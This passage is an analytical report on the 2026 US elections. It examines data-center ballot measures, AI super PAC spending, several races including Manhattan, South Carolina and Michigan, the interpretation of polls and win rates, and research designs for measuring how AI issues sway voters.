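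Several other Republicans who crossed Trump lost their primaries in 2026. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky lost in May, and Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who had voted to convict Trump in an impeachment trial, failed to reach a runoff. Trump also targeted seven Indiana Republicans for voting against his redistricting plan, and five of them lost, according to OPB's *Takeaways from Tuesday's primaries* (2026). Fiefia and Donalds disagreed with Trump about AI, but he did not punish them for it. Their victories may show that Republican voters don't mind such disagreement, or only that Trump did not care enough about AI to turn voters against them.

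## The November 2026 general election and the votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and voted against data centers in 40 of them. The same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress. One of their new senators was Annie Andrews of South Carolina, who had called her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline".

Unlike primary voters, nearly all November voters could choose by party. The exceptions were in a few places like San Francisco, where Scott Wiener beat a fellow Democrat. The ballot measures involved no candidates or parties, so they show how people vote when they decide an AI-related question directly.

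### The 41 ballot measures

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) put the number of exceptions at two, without naming them. But Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also found only Harwood, so 40 of 41 is the better count.

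Some of the 40 results matter much more than others. Five were votes on complete bans, and 12 were on bans that had exceptions or covered only large data centers. Nine were advisory votes with no legal force. The votes were also far from a national referendum, since Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, including four about separate pieces of land in Wilmington.

The strictest measures ban data centers. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, "overwhelmingly" added a ban to the city charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Voters in Monterey Park, California, had already passed Measure NDC in June, which bans data centers citywide until voters choose to lift the ban. The vote was 10,321 to 1,362, or 88% in favor, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

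Other measures give residents a veto. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over half a million gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters must approve any project costing more than $450 million on the undeveloped parts of one industrial site. Ballotpedia News (2026) reported that a developer had proposed an $8 billion data center campus there. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions on future data centers in April by about two to one, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026).

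Mahoney reported that 77% of voters across the November measures rejected data center development, close to the 72% of adults who told Quinnipiac in September that they opposed an AI data center in their community. Voters in the places with these measures were probably more hostile to data centers than average, because more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which people tend to start where many of their neighbors already agree. Still, people voted much as the polls suggested they would, which rarely happened in the primaries.

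### Why opinion turned into votes so easily

In the hypothetical primary at the start, 70% of voters wanted AI regulated, but only 1.75% changed their vote, mostly because the others ranked AI too low or could not tell the candidates apart.

A ballot measure removes both obstacles. A Janesville resident who ranked data centers tenth among their concerns could vote on them without giving up anything on healthcare or prices, or voting against their party. The ballot also described the choice, so voters didn't have to work out where two candidates differed. If 70% of voters have an opinion, the result can reflect nearly all of them.

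The subject also helped, because people could see the proposed site and imagine the effect on their bills. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he asked people about their problems. In many towns, winning the vote would also stop a project, whereas electing one member of Congress guarantees very little.

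The data center measures are the clearest case in 2026 of worry about AI turning into votes. They are less encouraging for candidates, because the measures don't require the hardest step, which is getting people to rank AI above other things they want from a politician.

The data center votes also provide little evidence about support for rules on AI models, because the measures dealt with land, electricity, water and tax breaks. Perry, Ohio, for example, voted to require financial guarantees from developers of very large data centers that seek certain tax incentives. The requirement would be the same whether the computers were used to train a dangerous AI model or to stream films. Someone who thought the RAISE Act went too far could still vote for it, and some of the act's supporters could want the data center for its tax revenue.

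Enough restrictions on data centers could slow AI development by limiting computing power. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data center capacity. But the warning was about the whole election, including new governors who might restrict construction across their states. People who voted against a nearby data center were not necessarily trying to slow AI development.

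A local candidate can sometimes have nearly the same advantages as a ballot measure. In Festus, Missouri, a city of 12,000 where a developer planned a $6 billion data center, a Republican won a county primary after criticizing how officials had communicated about the project. The other Republicans had taken no public position on it, and no Democrat was running, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. Voters angry about the project could therefore tell whom to support and did not have to vote against their party. In Kansas, by contrast, Republicans nominated Ty Masterson for governor despite attacks over tax incentives that had helped bring data centers to the state.

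### South Carolina: Annie Andrews and Darline Graham

Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts AI spending for Graham lower, at nearly $4.1 million. White also notes that the spending began in her primary runoff, so part of it helped her win the nomination.

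The race attracted an unusually large share of this money. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Hashim described South Carolina as the only competitive race that Leading the Future took part in.

Andrews's ads presented Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about promoting his data center than about lowering people's living costs, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The nickname was therefore also an attack on Trump and on high prices, and it may have persuaded voters who cared about either of those but had no opinion on AI.

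Graham's defeat is less striking because Democrats also took Senate seats from Republicans in Ohio, Iowa, Maine, Texas and Kansas. AI groups spent only $81,000 in the Kansas race, and White lists cryptocurrency money but no AI money in Texas. By November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber, according to Bonatesta. A wave that size could have defeated Graham even if data centers had not been an issue.

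The ads may still have decided the race. One way to check would be to compare Andrews's vote share with those of the other Democrats on South Carolina's ballot. If hers was much higher, something about her race helped her, though it might have been Graham's weaknesses or Andrews's own appeal rather than the ads. The result shows that nearly $5 million from AI investors could not protect a senator in a bad year for her party, but not that South Carolinians wanted stricter rules for AI companies.

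Newsweek claimed more broadly that the lawmakers who most favored speeding up AI were the most likely to lose. Its scorecard rated members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters. But Republicans in Congress generally leaned toward the booster side on data centers, and 2026 was a terrible year for the party. To show that these views lost them votes, Newsweek would have to show that more skeptical Republicans in similar districts did better. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores. Newsweek reached 60% by counting Graham as a third because AI money had supported her.

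### Michigan: three Democrats and two AI plans

The leading candidates in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary in August differed widely on AI, unlike those in the San Francisco and Manhattan primaries.

Abdul El-Sayed released the most ambitious plan in late June. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* describes its three parts:

- **Public ownership.** A sovereign wealth fund would share AI companies' wealth with the public. El-Sayed took the idea from Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to create such a fund with a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies. El-Sayed would spend the money on education, job training, unemployment benefits and small business loans.
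- **Democratic governance.** Developers of frontier models would have to become public benefit corporations, which must balance profit with the public interest. Voters or public bodies would choose a majority of their board members. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta would have to give up their stakes in these companies.
- **Safety requirements.** An agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration would evaluate models before companies could release them. Companies would also have to work with federal health and emergency agencies to prevent biosecurity breaches.

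The last part goes well beyond the RAISE Act and SB 53, which mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. State Senator Mallory McMorrow's plan was about jobs. She proposed an apprenticeship program funded by a "token tax" on the amount of text and other data AI models process. Representative Haley Stevens, the party establishment's favorite, had not released an AI plan.

El-Sayed won narrowly. In November he beat Republican Mike Rogers, whom the conservative AI group Alliance for a Better Future had supported with just over $1 million.

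Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* described the August results as a rejection of data centers and of the pro-business Democrats who had supported them. That may be true of some voters, but the three parts of El-Sayed's AI plan were about who owns and controls AI companies and how safe their models are. Voters could oppose data centers without supporting public seats on an AI company's board.

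There is also little sign that voters chose based on the AI plans. When El-Sayed released his, polls already suggested that the race was mainly between him and Stevens. McMorrow had published her plan a month earlier and was behind Stevens, the only candidate without one. El-Sayed and Stevens also disagreed sharply over Israel. He had repeatedly criticized the Israeli government and AIPAC, while AIPAC's super PAC had spent more than $2 million to help her. Democrats could easily have chosen between them on that issue, or on whether they liked the party's leadership.

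El-Sayed's two victories show that a candidate can propose government approval of AI models and partial public control of AI companies and still win in a swing state. This may reassure politicians who fear making such proposals, although the proposals were less risky in such a good year for Democrats.

### What the polls asked about AI

In the last weeks of the campaign and again on election day, pollsters got very different answers about how much AI mattered. As in the earlier national polls, much depended on whether the question mentioned AI.

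| Poll | What it asked | Did the pollster mention AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue for your vote, in your own words | No | Under 0.5% named AI or data centers; 22% named the economy |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | Apparently, as one of the choices | 3% chose AI |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | Apparently, as one of the choices | 3% chose AI data centers |
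| NBC News exit poll, November | How much of a factor AI data centers were in your vote | Yes | 56% said crucial or major |

The first two results are from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and the third is from Reason. The exit poll figure appears in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

The exit poll is weak evidence that this was a data center election, though Reason treated it as proof. As with Gallup's October question about data center construction, people did not have to rank the issue against others or say which side they were on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. This is probably not independent confirmation, since the television networks have traditionally shared one exit poll.

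CBS News also reported that opposition to data centers had benefited Democrats, because most people who opposed one in their community voted Democratic. But that doesn't show that the issue won Democrats votes. About 54% of voters in the national exit poll chose a Democrat for the House, and large majorities opposed a local data center. Most opponents of a local data center would therefore have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote.

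A better test would compare opponents and supporters of data centers within the same party. Even then, some people may have turned against data centers because they already disliked Trump, one of the few national politicians who praised data centers. Meier and Campbell interviewed the same voters three times to deal with this kind of problem, whereas an exit poll interviews each voter only once.

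The same difficulty affects a result from Ohio, where voters who opposed local data centers favored Democrat Sherrod Brown over Senator Jon Husted, according to CBS News (2026). People who thought the economy was bad also favored Brown, and many of them probably opposed local data centers too.

### Party loyalty and prices

Most Republicans in the exit polls also opposed a data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, which suggests that the issue had limited influence on their votes.

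ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), which covers almost 80,000 voters, shows that 98% of Democrats voted for their party's House candidate. Even in such a bad year for their party, 93% of Republicans voted for its candidate, while 6% voted for a Democrat. Republicans were a third of the electorate, so those who crossed over were about 2% of all voters. If they had all switched because of data centers, the issue would have moved the gap between the parties by four points, enough to decide a close race. But these Republicans had plenty of other reasons to switch.

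Independents, another third of the electorate, were freer to vote on issues and favored Democrats by 56% to 39%. Some of them may have been Republicans until recently. If so, the 93% overstates how loyal the party's voters had been. These figures don't show whether AI influenced how independents voted.

Prices are a better explanation for the size of the Democratic victory. CBS News (2026) reported that, for the second election in a row, most voters said inflation was a hardship for them, and more people said their finances had worsened over the previous two years. Both groups favored Democrats. In 2024, economic complaints had helped Trump win, when data centers were hardly a political issue. Voters seem to have punished the party in power both times. Knox (2026) reported that Democrats were ahead on every issue except immigration.

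Concerns about prices and data centers partly overlap. Reason argued that people dislike data centers mainly because they expect higher electricity bills, so some of the anger that polls record as concern about living costs is anger about data centers. A post-election survey by Hart Research supports this. Voters blamed data centers most for making energy prices worse, ahead of oil and gas companies and Trump, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

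In the same survey, voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points. Neither party had led in August, and in July half of adults had told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Democrats may have gained an advantage on this one AI-related issue, but the survey's sponsor, Climate Power, campaigns for clean energy and chose which results to publish. Voters may also have been expressing a general preference for Democrats, who by November led on nearly every issue.

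Democrats paid for $234 million of the $311 million spent on ads that mentioned AI data centers, and Republicans paid for $71 million. But Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis that Reason cited. This is weak evidence that the ads failed, because campaigns advertise most heavily in difficult races. Another explanation, suggested by Reason, is that Republican candidates had also turned against data centers. If so, voters who cared about data centers had no reason to prefer the Democrat.

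### Did the backlash shape the election?

In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, published in *Time* the day after the vote, Chow (2026) wrote that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races and contributed to Democratic victories. But Hashim wrote in Transformer the same day that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

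The backlash shaped what candidates said. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all took a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee, which posts public suggestions for outside groups' ads, mentioned AI or data centers in its suggestions for almost half of the key battleground races. Many of the suggestions attacked Republicans for supporting tax breaks for data center developers. In one Montana campaign ad, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

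But candidates can change what they talk about without changing how people vote. Hashim's account fits the evidence on votes better. Very few people named AI as their main issue, and Republicans who opposed data centers mostly stayed with their party. The strongest argument for Chow's account is that concern about AI overlaps with concern about electricity prices. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) accepted a version of this argument in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, writing that AI had probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. Nobody has measured how many more votes those issues decided because of AI, and many of the same people would have been angry about prices anyway.

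Before the election, Hashim and colleagues predicted that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI. That is probably right for the races that Democrats won comfortably, but less certain for the closest ones. The morning after the vote, a few dozen votes separated the Senate candidates in Mississippi. Votes changed by a single data center could have decided a race that close, and an exit poll would have been far too imprecise to detect them.

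## What single primaries and win records can and cannot show

The table compares eight 2026 primaries in which AI was an issue or AI groups spent heavily.

| Primary | Did the candidates differ on AI? | Did voters hear about AI? | AI groups' spending | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina 4th, Democratic | On data centers | Yes, late in the race | $1.6 million for Foushee | Age, Israel, a new map | Foushee won by 1 point |
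| Illinois 2nd, Democratic | Yes | Little, at least from the ads | $1.4 million for Jackson | Money from AIPAC-linked and crypto groups | Miller won |
| California 11th, all parties | On how strict the rules should be | Yes, among other subjects | $500,000 to a group backing Wiener | Housing, Israel, Pelosi's endorsement | Wiener finished first by 11 points |
| New York 12th, Democratic | Barely | Yes, constantly | $8 million against Bores, $19 million for him | Endorsements, Palantir, local ties | Lasher won by 4 points |
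| Utah Senate 18th, Republican | Yes | Yes, among local issues | None prominent | Property taxes, a hockey subsidy | Fiefia won by 39 points |
| Utah 2nd, Republican | On one data center | Yes, late in the race | None prominent | Trump's endorsement, redistricting | Moore won by 13 points |
| Florida governor, Republican | On data centers | Yes | Over $2 million from each network, all for Donalds | Trump's endorsement | Donalds won by 23 points |
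| Michigan Senate, Democratic | Yes, widely | Somewhat | None prominent | Israel, the party's leadership | El-Sayed won narrowly |

The candidates clearly disagreed about AI rules in only three of these primaries: the ones in Illinois and Michigan, and Doug Fiefia's in Utah. Candidates who wanted strict rules won in Utah and Michigan and lost in Illinois, but all three results have other plausible explanations. The AI networks spent the most in Manhattan, where the two leading candidates had sponsored the same AI law.

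### How few votes it takes

Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes, or 4.0% of the 107,890 ballots. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead, since each switch would have closed the gap by two votes. That is about one in 20 of Lasher's voters, or 2.0% of everyone who voted. A voter switching from another candidate would have closed the gap by only one vote, so Bores would have needed 4,304 of them, about one in six of the people who chose Schlossberg, Schwalbe or Conway.

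An issue that few people rank first can therefore decide a close primary, but only if the people who care about it see a difference between the candidates. In the hypothetical electorate at the start, 7% of voters wanted AI regulated and cared enough to vote on it, and half of those who could tell the candidates apart would have picked the pro-regulation candidate anyway. The result then depends on how many of the 7% can tell the candidates apart:

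| Share of the 7% who see a difference | Voters who switch | Change in the gap between the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1% | 4.2 points |
| 50% | 1.75% | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 0.35% | 0.7 points |

Only the first row shows a gain large enough for Bores to have won. The last row may be more realistic for his race, since Lasher could truthfully say that he had voted for the RAISE Act too. If Bores had faced a serious rival who opposed the law, the same level of concern about AI could have added several times as many votes to his total.

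### How much one result teaches

AI could have decided the Manhattan primary, but we can't conclude that it did. A simple calculation shows how little one result can prove, even under favorable conditions.

Suppose one view is that a record of regulating AI adds 3 points to a candidate's margin in a primary, and another is that it adds nothing. Suppose also that forecasters can estimate what the margin would have been without the record, but other factors, such as endorsements and scandals, push the actual margin above or below their estimate with a standard deviation of 8 points. About two-thirds of results would then fall within 8 points of what each view predicts. The 3-point effect and the 8-point standard deviation are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for AI.

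Call the difference between the actual margin and the forecast *x*. The evidence from a race is the probability of getting that *x* if the first view is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. If the errors follow a bell curve, the natural logarithm of this ratio is:

(x² − (x − 3)²) ÷ (2 × 8²) = (6x − 9) ÷ 128

Taking the logarithm lets us add up the evidence from independent races. If the record does add 3 points, *x* will average 3, so the expected evidence from one race is (18 − 9) ÷ 128, or about 0.07. That would move someone who initially thought the two views equally likely from 50% to about 52% confidence in the first one.

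Odds of ten to one correspond to about 91% confidence. Moving from even odds to ten to one requires evidence that adds up to the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30. Dividing 2.30 by 9/128 gives about 33 races.

Even if the record adds 3 points, about 43% of single races would favor the view that it adds nothing. With the evidence from 33 races combined, the chance of favoring that wrong view would still be about 14%. A dramatic result would not help much either. If a candidate beat the forecast by 12 points, the odds that the record adds 3 points rather than nothing would rise from one to one to only about 1.6 to one.

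The number of races needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If the record added 6 points instead of 3, about 8 races would be enough. If the record added 3 points but other causes had a standard deviation of 16 points, it would take about 131 races.

People who look only at who won need even more races, because they ignore the size of the margin. Under the original assumptions, they would need about 53 evenly matched races. They would learn almost nothing from a race in which the candidate was already 30 points ahead, because that candidate would win more than 99.9% of the time whichever view is right.

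The actual conditions are worse than those assumed in the calculation. There are few forecasts of what would have happened without a candidate's AI record. Bettors on prediction markets favored Lasher in March, but they already knew about Bores's AI law, so comparing the result with their odds cannot show how the law affected the vote. The races were also not independent, because the same national news and the same two AI networks affected many of them. Only three of the eight primaries in the table gave voters a clear choice on AI rules.

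### Why these races are not a fair sample

More races would not help if candidates who favor regulation also differ from their opponents in other ways that affect votes. There were several such differences in 2026, some of them caused by how the AI groups chose their races.

Donors pay attention to polls, and Sledge found that most of the $50.7 million the two networks spent in the primaries went to races where the outcome was in doubt. More than two-fifths of the total, $21.3 million, was spent for or against Bores. Anyone comparing races with and without AI money would therefore find narrower margins where the money was spent, even if the ads had changed no votes.

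The groups also prefer strong candidates. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. Legislators who sponsor a prominent AI law may also be strong candidates, because ambitious and well-connected legislators are more likely to get such a law passed. If they then win primaries, observers may credit the law for votes they won because of their other strengths.

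The districts were unusual too. New York's 12th has the highest income per person in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and Wiener ran in a city full of AI companies. Candidates also presumably talk about AI most where they expect it to help. An effect in Manhattan, even if measured well, might not apply to a district where few people have heard of Anthropic.

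Another problem is that many of the ads avoided AI. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto super PACs in Illinois promised to resist Trump and support liberal policies, and only occasionally mentioned their industries. If such an ad wins votes, it shows that ads about Trump can work in a Democratic primary.

In November, party affiliation was the biggest obstacle to isolating the effect of candidates' AI positions, as in Newsweek's comparison of AI boosters and skeptics. On Newsweek's five-point scale, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats averaged 1.97. The parties' averages were close in the other four categories: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. A comparison using only those four would better separate the effect of AI positions from that of party, especially if it also included the Republicans who kept their seats.

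### Win rates and safe seats

After the November election, a spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake told an industry newsletter that its side had won 86 of the 93 races in which it spent money, or about 92%. Molly White, who runs Tech Influence Watch, a tracker of crypto and AI money in politics, found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

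Those figures add up to 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%, which is close to the rate the spokesman gave. But Fairshake could have lost all 18 competitive races and still claimed an 80% success rate. Its ten wins in those 18 races are hard to distinguish from chance, since a coin tossed 18 times comes up heads at least ten times about 41% of the time.

A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. According to White, Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, including 32 incumbents, and 27 of the 39 had at least a 90% chance of winning. Fairshake claimed a 91% win rate that year and said this proved that voters had been "clear".

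The win record is weaker when measured in dollars. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent in the 2026 elections backed losing candidates. White's *Election results* reports that the crypto and AI groups together achieved their aims in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but that only 72% of the $133.8 million they spent there was on the winning side. On average, they spent more per seat where they lost.

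White's split is much more informative than the overall win rate, but it has limits. Tech Influence Watch's *Elections* counts a general election race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, rated it a toss-up or leaning toward one party. It uses ratings from October 20 for the Senate and October 23 for the House. If early spending had already turned a close race into a safe one, the tracker would count it as safe, and the competitive record would not include the money's effect. Winning 10 of 18 might also be impressive if most of those candidates had started as underdogs. To judge that, we would need to know how many were expected to win before Fairshake spent anything.

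White argued that the November results showed more clearly whether voters were turning against heavy tech spending. The morning after the election, White listed 12 competitive races that had been called, and the side with crypto or AI support had lost nine. But we would also expect these results from a Democratic wave. Democrats beat Republicans in all nine of those races and won 11 of the 12 overall. The remaining race, in Nebraska, was between a Republican and an independent.

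Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races, and all three losing candidates were Republicans. Tech Influence Watch's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money* found that 73% of the crypto groups' supportive spending went to Republicans, which helps explain the losses.

Party waves matter much less in primaries, where the crypto groups did better. Of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million, or 64%, backed winners. This is some evidence that the November losses had more to do with party than with anger at tech money. But the groups may have been good at choosing candidates who were already likely to win, so it doesn't show that their money won the primaries. They also had expensive failures, including the $10.3 million they spent against Juliana Stratton, who won the Illinois Senate primary.

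Sherrod Brown's 2024 and 2026 Senate races show why it is risky to credit money with an election result. Fairshake took credit when Brown lost his Ohio seat in 2024, but he won in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop his return. Judging the money's effect by who won would mean calling it decisive in 2024 and useless in 2026. A simpler explanation for both results is that 2024 was a bad year for Ohio Democrats and 2026 was a good one.

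### The AI networks' record

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. A single win rate for all this spending would be weak evidence about AI regulation, because the two main networks wanted different things.

By mid-April, Transformer listed six decided races in which AI groups had spent heavily, and their candidates had won five. One winner, Valerie Foushee, had support from advocates of stronger AI safeguards, while the other four had support from Leading the Future, which wants lighter national rules. In Florida, groups from both sides supported Byron Donalds, so both could claim his victory. The combined record shows how often AI groups backed winners, but it doesn't show which position on AI won.

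A network's win record can also depend on whether it covers only primaries or includes November results. Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's Republican primary in North Carolina's 1st District. Buckhout won the nomination but lost in November, after Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against her. Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, and he also lost in November.

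The scoring rule can count a result as a success even if it does little for a group's cause. Tech Influence Watch typically considers a group's goal achieved if the candidate it supported won or the one it opposed lost. By that rule, Leading the Future succeeded in Manhattan because Bores lost. But the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI law. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Lasher could be worse for the industry. Ball thought it was not crazy to argue that the network should have supported Bores, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

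The pro-safeguards side's best result in a competitive race came in Colorado's 8th District. In November, Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who ran on regulating AI, unseated Republican Gabe Evans, whom Newsweek rated an AI booster. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, and Chris Larsen's super PAC had spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary. Rutinel and Evans, unlike Bores and Lasher, seem to have been far apart on AI. But as in South Carolina, the Democratic wave could explain the result even if AI had no effect.

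Leading the Future mostly avoided such tests in the fall. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats, and ended the cycle with just over $20 million left. Its win rate in those seats would look good but would be little evidence that its spending mattered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right, but the election results alone cannot show that, because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without the money.

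### Did the spending frighten politicians?

Kovacevich thinks AI groups spend partly to send politicians a signal. Before the Manhattan primary, White similarly told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, but that the winning side would use its victories to threaten other candidates.

Legislators deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill have to consider how likely they are to be attacked over it, how many votes the attacks might lose them and how many votes the bill might win. If they believe that the attacks are dangerous and that voters don't care about AI, they have good reason to avoid the subject.

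Congressional staff thought few voters cared about AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, a survey of senior staffers ahead of the midterms, only 6% put AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% listed inflation and the cost of living. These beliefs roughly match the polls in which people name issues in their own words. They also mean that a promise of votes from people worried about AI was unlikely to outweigh a threat of several million dollars in attack ads.

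Bores's defeat could plausibly make legislators more cautious. He was the bill's main sponsor in the Assembly, and he lost after facing $8 million in attacks, while a co-sponsor attracted no such campaign and won. An ambitious legislator might conclude that leading the effort to regulate AI is riskier than voting for it. Fewer legislators could then be willing to write AI bills, even if the bills lost little support in votes.

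Supporters of regulation saw the result differently. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Politico that Leading the Future had been "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race, but that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of it. Brad Carson of Public First called the result a "strategic victory" because it had shown how much money the AI safety movement could raise. Kovacevich dismissed this as spin after a failure.

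All three have a stake in how legislators interpret the race, so what people did afterward is more useful evidence. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. Ending such attacks would make it less of a threat to candidates, whatever its reasons. Two days after the primary, the network announced $600,000 in support for Jay Feely, a Republican running for the House in Arizona.

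Several politicians kept pursuing AI rules, which is good evidence that the threat did not silence everyone. Lasher promised to work for much the same AI agenda as Bores, and Fiefia told Axios he would continue his work on AI in the Utah Senate. Axios concluded from the June primaries that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic. Days later, El-Sayed released a plan in Michigan that was much stricter than the RAISE Act.

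It is weaker evidence that the threat had no effect, because politicians who drop an idea for a bill leave no public trace, unlike those who announce that they will regulate AI. Lasher and Fiefia had also just won, so they had less reason to be afraid than a legislator facing a difficult primary the next year.

Legislators may have become bolder because the White House and OpenAI had become less opposed to regulation, even if they still feared the super PAC Leading the Future. Politico noted that when Leading the Future named Bores as its target in November 2025, the Trump administration and the leading AI companies largely agreed that the industry should face as few rules as possible. By June, the White House was more interested in regulating frontier models, and OpenAI supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced ones. Carson credited pressure from Public First's super PACs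 for OpenAI's decision to distance itself from Leading the Future.

Lobbying also makes the effect of campaign money harder to isolate. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, Michigan Public reported, citing the campaign finance group Issue One. If a member drops an AI bill after meeting a company's lobbyist, the reason could be the lobbyist's arguments, the fear of attack ads or both.

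The day before the Manhattan primary, Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued that crypto's methods don't work for AI. Two differences support this view. Few voters felt strongly about cryptocurrency in 2024, so a politician could give in to the industry without upsetting many people, but one who gives in to AI companies has to worry about voters who dislike data centers. AI also has two rival networks, so a politician attacked by one may get help from the other.

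But the groups that spent $19 million for Bores were defending the best-known target in the country, and they are unlikely to do the same for every state legislator who sponsors an AI bill. How much their spending reassures legislators depends on whether they help the next, less famous target.

### Studies that could answer the question

Katie Harbath, a former public policy official at Facebook, told Michigan Public that the AI groups' spending was "a real experiment" in whether money could sway these races. It was an experiment only in the everyday sense, because nobody assigned the money at random or set up a comparison group. Researchers could get better evidence from several other designs, each of which would answer a different part of the question.

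In a voter panel, researchers interview the same people several times during a campaign, as Meier and Campbell did in 1972. In Manhattan, the first interviews would have had to happen before November 17, 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores as its target. Researchers would ask people how much they cared about AI, which candidate they thought would regulate it more, and whom they planned to vote for. Later interviews would show whether people who cared about AI from the start moved toward Bores after learning about his law.

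A panel of 1,000 voters could measure the share who switched reasonably well. If 2% (20 people) moved from Lasher to Bores, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points. Finding out why they switched would be harder, because people who learn about a candidate's AI law probably follow politics more closely and may differ from other voters in many other ways.

A campaign group could randomly assign households to get an ad about a candidate's AI law, an ad about the same candidate's housing policy, or no ad. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the AI message worked better than the housing message. To test whether attacks backfire, the campaign could show an attack ad to two more groups and tell one of them that AI investors had paid for it.

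To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in support at the usual 5% significance level, these experiments would require interviews with about 9,800 people in each group. Three groups of that size would have included more than a quarter of everyone who voted in the Manhattan primary. Researchers could interview fewer people if they also asked about vote intention before the ads ran, because they could then measure changes in each person's support. They could also avoid interviews entirely by assigning whole precincts to different ads and comparing the official results. Either side could have run such a test for a small part of the $27 million that AI groups spent for and against Bores, by holding back some of its ads at random.

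**Comparisons across media markets.** Bird and Peress's study of presidential primaries shows how researchers can learn from ads that were not randomly assigned. The method would not work in New York's 12th District, which lies within a single television market. It could work in a statewide race such as Florida's, where one network advertised Trump's endorsement of Donalds and the other his stand on AI. If some markets saw more of one message than the other, researchers could compare neighboring counties on either side of a market boundary.

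Because both ads supported Donalds, the comparison would show which message won him more votes. It would be misleading if the networks had aimed each ad at places where they expected it to succeed, so researchers compare neighboring counties. The growth of streaming weakens this method because campaigns can show different ads to different homes in the same county.

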